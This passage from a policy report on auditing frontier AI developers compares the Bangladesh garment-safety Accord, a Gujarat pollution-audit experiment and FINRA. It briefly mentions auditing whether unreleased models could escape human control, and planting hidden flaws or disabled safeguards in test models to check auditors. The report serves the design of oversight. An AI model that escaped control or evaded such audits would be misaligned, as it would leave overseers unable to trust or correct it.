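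Most buyers of AI models do not send inspectors to the developer. A bank may ask how a developer protects the bank's data and how often the model makes mistakes. It has less reason to pay for investigating whether the developer's unreleased models could escape human control, since most of the harm would fall on people outside the bank. Brundage and colleagues hope that many customers could rely on one assessment. This is plausible for data protection and error rates, but customers alone are unlikely to fund audits of the most serious risks.

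Governments could create the missing demand. If several required an audit before buying or approving a model, developers would have the same reason as airlines to want one report that everyone accepted. The governments would then have to agree on what the audit should cover. If the shared standard followed the most lenient government's requirements, as some IOSA standards do, it might leave out the risks that most worried the others.

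## Clothing brands: the Bangladesh Accord on factory safety

Clothing brands, like drug makers, buy from factories they do not own. In 2013 many of them signed the Bangladesh Accord with trade unions. Under the Accord, the brands jointly paid for safety inspections of their suppliers, and the unions could take a brand to arbitration if it broke its promises.

The brands were responding to the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in the Savar district of Dhaka. Large cracks appeared in the building on 23 April 2013. A bank, shops and offices on the lower floors closed the next day, but several thousand garment workers went in. The building collapsed, killing at least 1,138 people. *When Industrial Democracy meets Corporate Social Responsibility*, which compares the Accord with a rival scheme, links the disaster to the workers' lack of a strong collective voice to refuse unsafe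 work.

### Why the brands' own inspections had failed

Brands had inspected factories in Bangladesh for years, but each chose and paid its own inspectors and controlled what they reported. Despite these inspections, seven fires and building collapses killed more than 200 workers in 2005 and 2006, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *Questions and Answers on the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety* (2019). A later fire at That's It Sportswear, which supplied Gap and VF, killed 29. In early 2011 labour groups asked the brands for independent inspections and help with repair costs, but the brands refused. The Consortium is a labour rights group that helps oversee the Accord, so it is not a neutral source.

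Gap helped write an earlier agreement with labour groups but would not sign it. In October 2012, six months before Rana Plaza collapsed, Gap announced that it would monitor its factories alone, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *History Bangladesh Safety Accord*.

These inspections had little effect because nobody had to act on them. A brand could keep an alarming report private and continue buying from the factory. If it demanded fire doors, the factory had to pay for them out of what brands paid for its clothes. Other brands that used the same factory could free-ride on the improvement.

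### What the brands promised

The unions and brands finished the contract, the *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013), less than three weeks after the collapse. The first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, eight Bangladeshi unions and two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, according to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*. By July 2015, 220 brands had signed.

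Each brand's contribution depended on how much clothing it bought from Bangladesh:

contribution = programme cost × (brand's volume ÷ all signatories' volume), up to $500,000 a year

Suppose the programme costs $10 million and one brand accounts for 8% of the volume. Its share would be $800,000, but the cap would limit its payment to $500,000, and other brands or donors would have to cover the remaining $300,000. The cap made joining more attractive to the largest buyers, whose orders gave the scheme much of its power over factories.

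A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats each for companies and unions. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair, who had no vote under the Bangladesh Accord's *Accord Governance Regulations*. Neither side could therefore outvote the other if all members voted with their own side.

The brands paid for the inspections. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not also work for a company, union or factory. It set the inspector's pay, but could not interfere with the timing of inspections or the publication of reports unless there was clear evidence of incompetence or wrongdoing.

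The inspector had two weeks to send a report to the factory, its workers' representatives and the brands, and at most six weeks to publish it with any repair plan. The public could see which factories were dangerous, but not which brands bought from them or how much.

Brands had to make their suppliers carry out repairs by fixed deadlines. If a factory refused to take part, brands had to warn it and eventually stop buying from it. They also had to negotiate prices or other terms that made the repairs affordable, and could use loans or pay for the work directly. For the first two years, they promised to keep orders at their main factories at or above previous levels, if commercially viable. Without such a promise, a factory owner might have borrowed for repairs and then lost the customers who had demanded them.

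Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably thought unsafe, and factories had to keep paying them for up to six months during a closure for repairs. In March 2014 Accord engineers judged that the building housing the Softex factory was in danger of collapse. The workers left that day and later received three months' wages on top of what they had earned.

### Taking a brand to arbitration

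A dispute under the Accord first went to the steering committee, which had 21 days to vote on it. Either side could then ask for binding arbitration, in which a private panel decides the dispute instead of a court. A court in the brand's home country could enforce the panel's decision.

In *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights Part II* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2013), an arbitration scholar welcomed the brands' commitment but criticised the drafting of the Accord's arbitration clause, which did not name an institution to administer cases or a city to host them. The parties had to settle these matters when the first disputes arose. The 2018 version of the Accord named the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague.

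IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two global brands in July and October 2016. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, they argued that the brands had failed to make factories remove hazards on time and to ensure that the factories could afford to pay for the work. The brands objected that the claims were inadmissible. In September 2017 the three arbitrators rejected that objection but ordered the parties to keep the brands' names confidential, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (2018).

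One brand settled in December 2017 and the other in January 2018, two months before the planned hearing. IndustriALL (2018) announced that the brands had met the terms, which included paying more than $2.3 million towards factory repairs. The arbitrators closed both cases in July 2018.

UNI's general secretary, Christy Hoffman, said the cases proved that the Accord could hold companies accountable. They do show that unions could force a brand to answer a claim and could obtain money for repairs. But the arbitrators never decided whether either brand had broken the contract, so other brands did not learn how much they had to do to make repairs affordable. The first settlement took 17 months to reach. The unions had to deposit an initial €150,000 for the two cases (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Termination Order*, 2018), on top of their lawyers' fees. The brands were kept anonymous, which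 spared them bad publicity.

Arbitration also made it harder for brands to leave the Accord, whereas Responsible Care had no comparable way to keep chemical companies from leaving. The Accord's 2013 contract committed signatories for five years with no early withdrawal clause, so unions could bring a claim against a brand that stopped paying in the third year.

A brand could still decline to sign the next contract. The successor agreement of September 2021 began with only 77 brands, according to IndustriALL's *Brands commit to long-term future and expansion of International Accord* (2023), though many more joined later. The current framework agreement makes this less likely by renewing automatically for three years unless one side gives 90 days' notice, according to the International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026).

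### The Alliance

Walmart, Gap, Target and VF declined to join the Accord and helped set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which had almost 30 members, mostly from the United States. The table compares the Alliance's terms with the Accord's. Much of the Alliance column relies on the Worker Rights Consortium's critical account of the scheme in its first year.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance |
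|---|---|---|
| Contributions | Scaled to purchases, up to $500,000 a year | $1 million a year from some members |
| Control | Equal company and union seats | Board chosen by the companies |
| Inspectors | Under an independent chief inspector | Some inspections run by member companies |
| Reports | Public within six weeks | No duty to publish every report in detail |
| Repairs | Fixed deadlines, with brands making them affordable | Critical repairs due by July 2018, with loans optional for members |
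| Factories that refuse | Brands must stop buying | Each brand judges whether a factory is unsafe |
| Enforcement | Unions can seek arbitration | Members only, with expulsion as the penalty |

Money does not explain the difference between the Accord and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. The *Alliance Member Agreement* set a goal of $50 million in contributions over five years, and the Alliance's largest contributors expected to pay twice the maximum under the Accord.

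Companies joined both the Accord and the Alliance by choice, and Alliance members took on legally binding commitments to fund and support its work, as the law professor Bjoern Fasterling points out in *Bangladesh Accord laws that lack bite*. It is therefore too simple to call the Accord binding and the Alliance voluntary. But no one outside the Alliance could enforce its members' commitments. If Walmart and Gap both found a deadline inconvenient, neither had much reason to challenge the other.

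### Repairs under the two schemes

The Accord's inspectors found more than 122,000 safety violations in its first five years or so, according to Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Accord on Fire and Building* (2020). Repairs took much longer than the brands and unions had hoped. By the start of its final year, the Accord had covered more than 1,600 factories. Only 65 had completed every repair from their initial inspections, although more than 400 had completed over 90%, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports. The Clean Clothes Campaign later put the overall share of hazards corrected at 89%.

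The Alliance reported a slightly higher figure. It had completed 93% of repairs when it closed in 2018, and 428 factories had finished their initial repair plans, according to The Financial Express' *93pc remediation of Alliance units done* (2018).

This result is awkward for the Accord's supporters, because the Worker Rights Consortium had written that no programme could succeed without provisions that the Alliance lacked, yet Alliance factories made most of their repairs. The two percentages are not fully comparable, because the Alliance also removed 178 factories from its approved list for lack of progress, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Such removals can make an average look better, as with IATA's registry, but they also show that the Alliance was willing to drop factories even though no union could force it to.

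The overall percentages also don't show how dangerous the remaining hazards were. About three years in, the Alliance had completed 63% of all repairs but only 55% of high-priority ones, according to The Daily Star's *63pc repair works complete in Alliance factories*.

Neither scheme reached the whole industry. NYU Stern (2017) estimated that in March 2017 the two together covered 2,256 factories and about 63% of workers in exporting factories. Years later, a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, in Dhaka, killed at least 16 people who could not escape because the exits were locked. The Accord's brands had not listed those premises as suppliers.

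By 31 August 2026 the Accord's successor covered 1,759 factories and 2.8 million workers in Bangladesh. Inspectors had recorded almost 294,000 safety findings, with average repair progress of 81%, according to Textalks' *International Accord reaches 300 brands as Pakistan safety programme expands* (2026). The percentage is lower than the earlier 89%, but factories have not necessarily become less safe, since inspectors have added many findings.

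### What independent studies found

In the Garment Supply Chain Governance Project's *Interim Report* (2018), workers reported better conditions. In *Binding Power*, Anner (2018) found sweeping improvements in building safety despite a "sourcing squeeze" on suppliers, and credited the Accord's binding terms and the real power it gave workers' representatives. This explanation seems plausible, but the Alliance's repair record suggests that the buyers' threat to take their orders elsewhere also mattered a great deal.

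The best causal evidence comes from a randomised trial with the Alliance. It tested a narrow part of the scheme, the enforcement of a Bangladeshi law requiring factories to have safety committees of workers and managers. Boudreau (2020), in *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, randomly assigned 41 of 84 supplier factories to enforcement and compared them with the other 43.

Enforcement made factories more likely to comply with the law. It also improved measures of physical safety and awareness, with no sign of a significant loss of efficiency. In a later summary, *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau calls the improvement in safety small but statistically significant. The gains came from better-managed factories. In poorly managed ones, safety and compliance did not improve, and workers' job satisfaction fell.

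The trial is good evidence that buyers can make suppliers follow a safety rule. It did not test whether engineers' inspections prevent buildings from collapsing, or whether the Accord's contract worked better than the Alliance's. The results for poorly managed factories are discouraging, because those factories may need outside pressure most.

### The dispute over local control

Foreign companies responded to unsafe factories in Bangladesh with two five-year programmes, the Accord and the Alliance, and it was unclear who should take over when they ended. The Alliance closed, and its brands planned to hire a local company to monitor their suppliers. The Accord's members signed a new agreement, but in May 2018 Bangladesh's High Court ordered the successor programme to stop by 30 November, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*. The Accord appealed.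 Its members were prepared to hand inspections to a national regulator only once a credible one existed.

They eventually agreed to create the RMG (ready-made garment) Sustainability Council, which took over inspections, training and complaints in June 2020. Unions, brands and the Bangladeshi industry have seats on its board, whereas under the 2013 contract suppliers had a seat only on an advisory board.

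Local industry may be more willing to support inspections that it helps run, and it now shares responsibility for funding them. But factory owners help govern the body that inspects their factories. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Memo on the RMG Sustainability Council* objects to the owners' influence and complains that some international brands have sometimes supported the owners.

The largest buyers now pay much less than the original cap. A brand that buys at least $500 million of clothes a year from Bangladesh owes $84,000 for the country programme in 2026, according to the International Accord's *Annual Signatory Fees Year 3* (2025). A brand that buys $100 million from no more than 25 factories owes $18,000. That is 0.018% of its purchases, about twice the rate for a brand that buys $1 billion. Some fees also depend on the number of factories, which makes sense because each factory needs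 its own inspections.

Brands and unions extended the model to Pakistan in 2023, and 300 brands had signed the overall framework by September 2026. The Bangladesh agreement was due to expire on 31 December 2026, and the two sides were preparing to negotiate its renewal.

### Auditing suppliers and auditing oneself

The brands paid for audits of their suppliers' factories. A bad report could cost a brand money, but the factory had to make the repairs and risked losing its customers. A frontier developer in a shared scheme would pay for audits of itself, so its position would be closer to that of the Bangladeshi factory owners, who now help to fund and govern their own inspections.

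The unions' right to take brands to arbitration is more relevant to AI, because it covered promises the brands made about their own conduct. When OpenAI gave its assessors less than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised, critics could complain but had no contract to enforce. A similar agreement for AI would need a party like the unions that has a stake in the outcome, has enough money for a long dispute and is independent of the developers.

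## Pollution audits in Gujarat: an experiment on who pays the auditor

The Bangladesh Accord replaced brands' own inspectors with inspectors under a joint body, but it changed so much else that its record cannot isolate the effect of their independence. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat in 2009 and 2010 came much closer to isolating it. Researchers let some factories, chosen at random, keep choosing and paying their own auditors, and gave the others auditors whom they neither chose nor paid. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the assigned auditors reported far more truthfully and that their factories then polluted less.

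### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court introduced the audits in 1996 because government inspections had failed to enforce pollution limits. Plants that were likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an audit firm every year. The firm visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

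The court had tried to limit conflicts of interest. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any auditor who filed inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did not work. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) add in their report to a funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, that many of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

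The researchers checked the auditors' reports by sending staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning. One pollutant, particulate matter (the dust and soot from boiler chimneys), had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old rule reported 7% of plants over this limit, but the repeat measurements found 59% over it.

The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously, with 73% of them falling between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. Only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range, which suggests that the clustering didn't come from plants cleaning up just enough to pass. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Auditors had apparently made some clean plants look worse than they were, perhaps because writing down a passing number was cheaper than measuring.

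### Four changes to the auditor's job

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. About nine in ten were textile factories. The researchers placed 233 plants under new terms and left 240 under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
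2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. The engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these checks but not when they would happen.
4. In the second year, accurate auditors earned more.

To set the accuracy pay, the researchers calculated an error for each pollutant:

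error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely readings vary, puts different pollutants on a common scale. The researchers averaged the errors for water and air separately, then averaged the two results. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average payment was still 45,000 rupees, so accuracy could be rewarded without taking more money from the pool.

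The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. The study's funders included the International Growth Centre, the US National Science Foundation and 3ie, a non-profit that pays for evaluations of development programmes. The experiment tested how auditors behave when they are paid from a common fund. Because the plants did not contribute, it did not test whether companies would pay into such a fund, as Koivula and Tlaie's proposal for AI would require.

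### More truthful reports, less pollution

Near the end of the second year, the researchers compared auditors' readings in both groups with repeat measurements. The table shows the share of particulate readings that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' readings | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Plants under the old terms | 73% | 19% |
| Plants under the new terms | 39% | 14% |

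Under the old terms, 29% of readings across all pollutants falsely showed that a plant had met the limit. The new terms cut these false reports by about 80%.

Nine audit firms worked under both sets of terms in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported higher pollution at plants that had not chosen it than at plants that had. Even if more honest firms volunteered for the new terms, that cannot explain the whole result. The finding suggests that a scheme can improve the work of existing auditors by giving them better terms.

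About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found that it was, on average, 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new terms. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the economists' research network, gives the reduction as 28%. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old terms also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reason to think those readings were genuine.

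The dirtiest plants made almost all of the pollution cuts, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely imposed harsh penalties for small violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

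A companion experiment tested what happened when the regulator inspected plants more often. Recently retired officials roughly doubled visits, from two to four a year. Duflo and colleagues reported in their preliminary analysis that these plants received more citations for violations but did not cut pollution significantly. The researchers suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty. More frequent checks may achieve little if companies do not expect the findings to lead to penalties.

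The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including repeat checks and pollution equipment, and brought benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant under the new terms received all the changes together. The sample was too small to test them separately. The 80% fall in false reports therefore should not be cited as the effect of pooled payment alone. That figure also comes from the second year, when accuracy pay was in force.

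Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on each other. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, lenient auditors would get more work. If the researchers had only raised the fee, auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent numbers. With random assignment but no repeat checks, plants could still have bribed auditors. This reasoning is convincing, but it comes from economic theory, not from a comparison within the experiment.

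The timing of the accuracy pay gives some further evidence. Auditors under the new terms reported more pollution from the start, before they could earn a bonus. Their readings then fell over the first year, while readings under the old terms stayed roughly flat. In the researchers' fitted trend, the gap between the groups had almost closed by the end of that year. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution under the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations.

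The bonus probably made auditors more accurate, since the plants are unlikely to have become so much dirtier so suddenly. The jump also suggests that the earlier decline came partly from auditors becoming lenient again, not just from plants polluting less. If so, a fixed fee and random assignment may lose some of their effect within a year unless auditors are also rewarded for accuracy.

But when auditors' pay changed at the start of the second year, the researchers also reassigned the auditors and showed them how accurate their first-year readings had been. Either step might have improved the reports. The researchers also found tentative signs that a recent repeat check, which auditors had not expected at plants under the old terms, made them more careful there.

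### What Gujarat and India adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved changes to its audit scheme in 2012 and issued a revised version, which cited the study, in January 2015. 3ie reports that the revised scheme included random assignment of auditors, a fee set in advance and repeat checks by academic auditors. Software assigns the auditors, so officials cannot favour a plant by picking a lenient one. According to J-PAL, the plants pay for the audits, but at a fixed price.

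Gujarat thus kept the ban on choosing an auditor but dropped the outside funding. IATA made a similar change when it began to select the audit team while airlines continued to pay. This arrangement is easier to finance than a donor-funded pool, and it still stops a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

The scheme has had problems since the reform. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national audit office, found that the environmental auditors had measured noise only in the daytime in every case it checked. The regulator had not raised auditors' failures with them. In January 2022 the government accepted that there was room for improvement and said it would consider publishing the audit reports. Random assignment gives auditors less reason to favour the plants they audit, but does not make them thorough if nobody acts on careless work.

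In August 2025 India issued national rules for environmental audits. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) requires auditors to be randomly assigned and bars them from having family or financial ties to the company they audit. But the rules also list audits assigned by the company itself among auditors' duties, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. They leave audit fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention the conflicts of interest that payment can create, although the Gujarat study had shown how serious these could be.

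### Six developers instead of 473 plants

Of the Gujarat reforms, the ban on choosing one's own auditor would be the easiest for frontier developers to adopt. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, recommends that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. A joint body could choose auditors or run such a fund without having hundreds of members.

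A lottery would add less because there are few qualified auditors. Suppose five organisations could audit a developer, but two have financial ties to it and one is busy. The draw would then be between the remaining two, and the developer could cultivate good relations with both. The developer still could not dismiss the auditor it was assigned, which is probably a more valuable protection than the lottery.

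Annual lotteries would also waste scarce expertise. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend a lot of time learning about a client, as in financial auditing. This applies strongly to AI, where assessors may need security screening and weeks to understand a company's systems. But auditors who get to know a company's staff well may become reluctant to criticise them.

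A fee set in advance would also work with six companies, but it would not remove every financial tie. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that worked only for six developers and charged each the same would get about 17% of its fees from each. It could take on other clients to reduce that share, or a pool could pay it, though it would then depend on the pool. A joint body would need to fix the terms of access as well as the fee, because a developer could otherwise reward a lenient auditor with early access to its next model.

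Repeat checks would be harder to copy in AI. The colleges that checked the auditors in Gujarat never competed with them for the plants in the study. The second team in an AI audit might come from a rival organisation that expects its own audits to be checked by the first team the next year. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute would be better placed to do the checks, if developers gave them the same access as the original auditor.

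The second team also needs something it can measure again. Both teams in Gujarat sampled the same chimney using the same methods, and there was a legal limit to compare the result with. A second AI team could rerun a specified test on the same version of a model, or check whether a monitoring system was switched on during a given week. But two honest teams might disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If a scheme paid auditors to match the second team's judgement, the auditors would have a reason to give the conventional answer instead of their own.

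One alternative is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical version by the economist David Rahman. For AI, a joint body might arrange for a developer to hide a known flaw in a test model or switch off a safeguard in a closed test system. The body would know about the flaw, so it could reward auditors who found it. This would test an auditor's skill more than its willingness to embarrass a real client, but it would at least identify auditors who were not looking carefully.

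Participation would matter more for AI developers than it did in Gujarat. In each year of the experiment, about 30% of the plants under the new terms filed no audit report, often without punishment, but the study still had plenty of reports to analyse. If two of six developers stayed out, a similar share of the industry would go unchecked, possibly including the companies with the most to hide.

The regulator's power to punish is the hardest part of the Gujarat scheme to replace. Truthful reports reduced pollution mainly at plants that risked losing their electricity, and a frontier developer faces no comparable penalty for a bad audit. Publishing the findings might put some pressure on developers through customers and insurers, but the experiment did not test this because the auditors sent their reports only to the plants and the regulator.

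## Securities brokers: the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority

US brokerage firms pay for a private auditor, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for more than 3,000 firms and inspects them. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, FINRA can punish firms itself. It fines them and can expel them, which usually ends their business. FINRA is the model for the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

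### A private body with legal powers

FINRA is a private, non-profit corporation registered in Delaware. According to Carlton Fields' *FINRA's Sky Isn't Falling (Just Yet)*, it runs brokers' qualification exams and refers suspected fraud and insider trading to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees it. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

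FINRA's power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves to join a registered national securities association, unless they trade only on an exchange they belong to. FINRA is the only such association for general brokerage, so most firms must join it.

FINRA proposes its own rules, but most need SEC approval, which gives them the force of law, according to Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire*. Fee changes are an exception and can take effect as soon as FINRA files them.

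A firm or broker that disputes a charge gets a hearing before a FINRA panel. The loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court. This can take many years. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA's Illegal 'Private' Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, whom FINRA penalised after a four-year investigation. He waited another four years for the SEC to decide his appeal, then two more while FINRA and the SEC reconsidered part of the case. The Alliance campaigns against FINRA's powers and probably chose an extreme example.

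### Entry and examinations

A new firm must show FINRA that it has enough capital, qualified managers and a workable system for supervising its staff. FINRA can reject the application or restrict the firm's business. Individual brokers must pass exams, which in 2026 cost $100 for the basic test and $395 for the general one. *FINRA cuts exam retake waiting periods for aspiring brokers* (Almazora, 2026) reports that from January 2027, candidates who fail will be able to retake an exam sooner.

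A federal appeals court ruled in June 2026 that a brokerage's owner is subject to FINRA's authority even if he never registered, according to InvestmentNews' *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts* (2026). The owner, Eric Smith, who founded the firm in 1998, had argued that FINRA had no power over him because he was unregistered.

Once firms are admitted, FINRA examines the riskiest about once a year and the others at least every four years. Its examiners look at how a firm sells investments, protects customers' money and supervises its brokers. Firms have long complained about repeated demands for the same information. FINRA's chief executive, Robert Cook, said in 2026 that FINRA had halved its requests for firms' trading records and cut another type of data request by 70%. Katten's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On 'FINRA Forward'*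 adds that FINRA was testing an internal library of firms' policies so that each examination team would not have to request them separately.

### From fines to expulsion

FINRA can caution, fine, suspend or expel a firm, or order it to repay customers. It can also suspend individual brokers or bar them from the industry. The figures below come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
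|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New disciplinary actions | 808 | 782 | 743 | 610 | 730 |
| Fines and surrendered profits ($ million) | 60.7 | 97.9 | 64.4 | 103.2 | 75.6 |
| Repayments to customers ($ million) | 25.2 | 47.0 | 26.2 | 7.5 | 24.0 |
| Firms expelled | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| People barred | 246 | 269 | 227 | 178 | 182 |

FINRA expelled 19 firms in these five years but barred 1,102 people. Barring a broker is often more practical than expelling a firm because it removes the person responsible without disrupting the firm's other customers.

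The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down 22% from 2024, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The firm uses a different method from FINRA, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Fines rose to $75 million because of a $26 million penalty against two Robinhood companies. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* reports that fines would have fallen by 15% without that penalty.

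Executives at small brokerages have complained privately for years that FINRA targets them because they cannot afford to fight back, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026). Case counts alone cannot show whether this is true, since small firms might also break the rules more often.

### What a firm pays

FINRA receives no taxpayer money. FINRA (2026) expects about $1.6 billion in operating revenue for the year. Roughly two-thirds comes from regulatory fees, mainly an assessment on each firm's gross income, a charge for each registered person and a fee on trades. In the filing for its latest fee increases, FINRA (2024) explains that it bases these three fees on a firm's size, staff and trading because they drive the cost of overseeing it, and that calculating the exact cost for every firm would not be feasible.

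Each rate in the income assessment applies only to the revenue within its band, as with income tax. The table applies the 2026 rates in FINRA's *Fee Adjustment Schedule* to two invented firms with annual revenues of $10 million and $10 billion.

| Revenue band | 2026 rate | Small firm pays | Large firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | flat $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| $1 million to $25 million | 0.1827% | $16,443 | $43,848 |
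| $25 million to $50 million | 0.3909% | – | $97,725 |
| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0779% | – | $38,950 |
| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0549% | – | $2,690,100 |
| $5 billion to $25 billion | 0.0597% | – | $2,985,000 |
| Over $25 billion | 0.1286% | – | – |
| **Total** | | **$17,643** | **$5,856,823** |
| **Share of revenue** | | **0.18%** | **0.06%** |

The large firm has a thousand times the revenue but pays only about 332 times as much. But the rates more than double at $25 million in revenue, drop sharply at $50 million and rise again for the largest firms. A firm with revenue of $50 million would pay $142,773, or 0.29% of that, a larger share than either firm in the table pays.

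Under FINRA's *Section 1 — Member Regulatory Fees*, a firm with revenue above $25 million pays the three-year average of its assessments if that is higher than the result of this calculation. This protects FINRA's income when markets fall, at the expense of firms whose revenue has just dropped.

The annual charge for staff is $245 for each of a firm's first five registered people, $235 for each of the next twenty and $225 for each one after that. A firm with 30 registered people therefore pays $7,050.

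The trading fee is normally $0.000195 for each share sold, up to $9.79 per trade, so a sale of 1,000 shares costs about 20 cents. Many firms pass the fee on to customers. FINRA set the fee to zero from October to December 2026 because heavy trading had brought in more money than it expected. Gayed (2026), in *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*, puts the saving at about $160 million. The third of firms that pay the most account for about 98% of the fee, so they would get nearly all of the saving. FINRA also postponed its planned fee increases, keeping the 2026 rates until the end of 2028.

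FINRA keeps fines out of its operating budget because a regulator that depended on them would have a reason to find more violations. It sets no target for fines and does not consider them when setting staff pay. The board or its finance committee must approve each use of the money, and FINRA publishes these uses every year. But the permitted uses include new technology and rebuilding FINRA's reserves, so FINRA still benefits from fines. The incentive to impose more of them is probably small, since the $75 million in fines for 2025 equals only about 6% of the operating expenses FINRA budgeted for 2026.

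When fees exceed what it needs, FINRA can return money to its members. It returned $50 million in 2025 and $100 million in March 2026. Meyer Wilson Werning (2026), a law firm that represents defrauded investors, wanted the second rebate to go to customers who had won arbitration awards but never been paid. It says nearly 30% of winning investors go unpaid, often because the brokerage has closed. The firm has a financial interest in such awards, but its criticism points to a real weakness in industry funding, which is that a surplus naturally looks like the industry's money even when customers have not been paid.

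### Why free-riding is nearly absent

A brokerage has little chance to free-ride because it cannot keep trading with the public if it leaves FINRA, whereas a chemical company could leave Responsible Care and keep selling chemicals. Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025) notes that expulsion from FINRA effectively shuts a firm out of US securities markets.

Because membership is compulsory, FINRA also does not need its name to attract firms. Membership in a club does little to set a firm apart once every firm has joined, but customers can still compare firms using FINRA's free public database of firms' and brokers' disciplinary records.

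Some free-riding remains. Certain trading firms used an exemption meant for exchange members to avoid joining FINRA while trading elsewhere, until the SEC narrowed it. Investment advisers, who manage money for clients, are also outside FINRA unless they work as brokers too. Members can also do only the minimum that their examiners will accept.

### Missed frauds and industry influence

FINRA and NASD repeatedly examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his Ponzi scheme, which collapsed in December 2008. FINRA replied, fairly, that Madoff ran the fraud through an advisory business it had no authority to inspect, but a review commissioned by its board found that examiners had come across facts they should have pursued. The SEC did have authority over that business but also missed the fraud despite detailed warnings, making this, like Davis-Besse, a case in which two overseers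 were not enough.

Critics also worry that the industry has too much influence over FINRA. The strongest evidence comes from its predecessor, NASD. In 1996 the SEC found that NASD had failed to police dealers who were coordinating their prices at investors' expense on Nasdaq, the stock market NASD then owned. NASD had to reduce the industry's control over its governance.

FINRA's board now includes public representatives and people from member firms. Its chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James and was re-elected in July 2026 (Randall, 2026, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*). *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026), published by the little-known news site Bureaucracy Times, says that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority. If the report is accurate, FINRA is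 trying to undo one of the main safeguards that followed the Nasdaq scandal.

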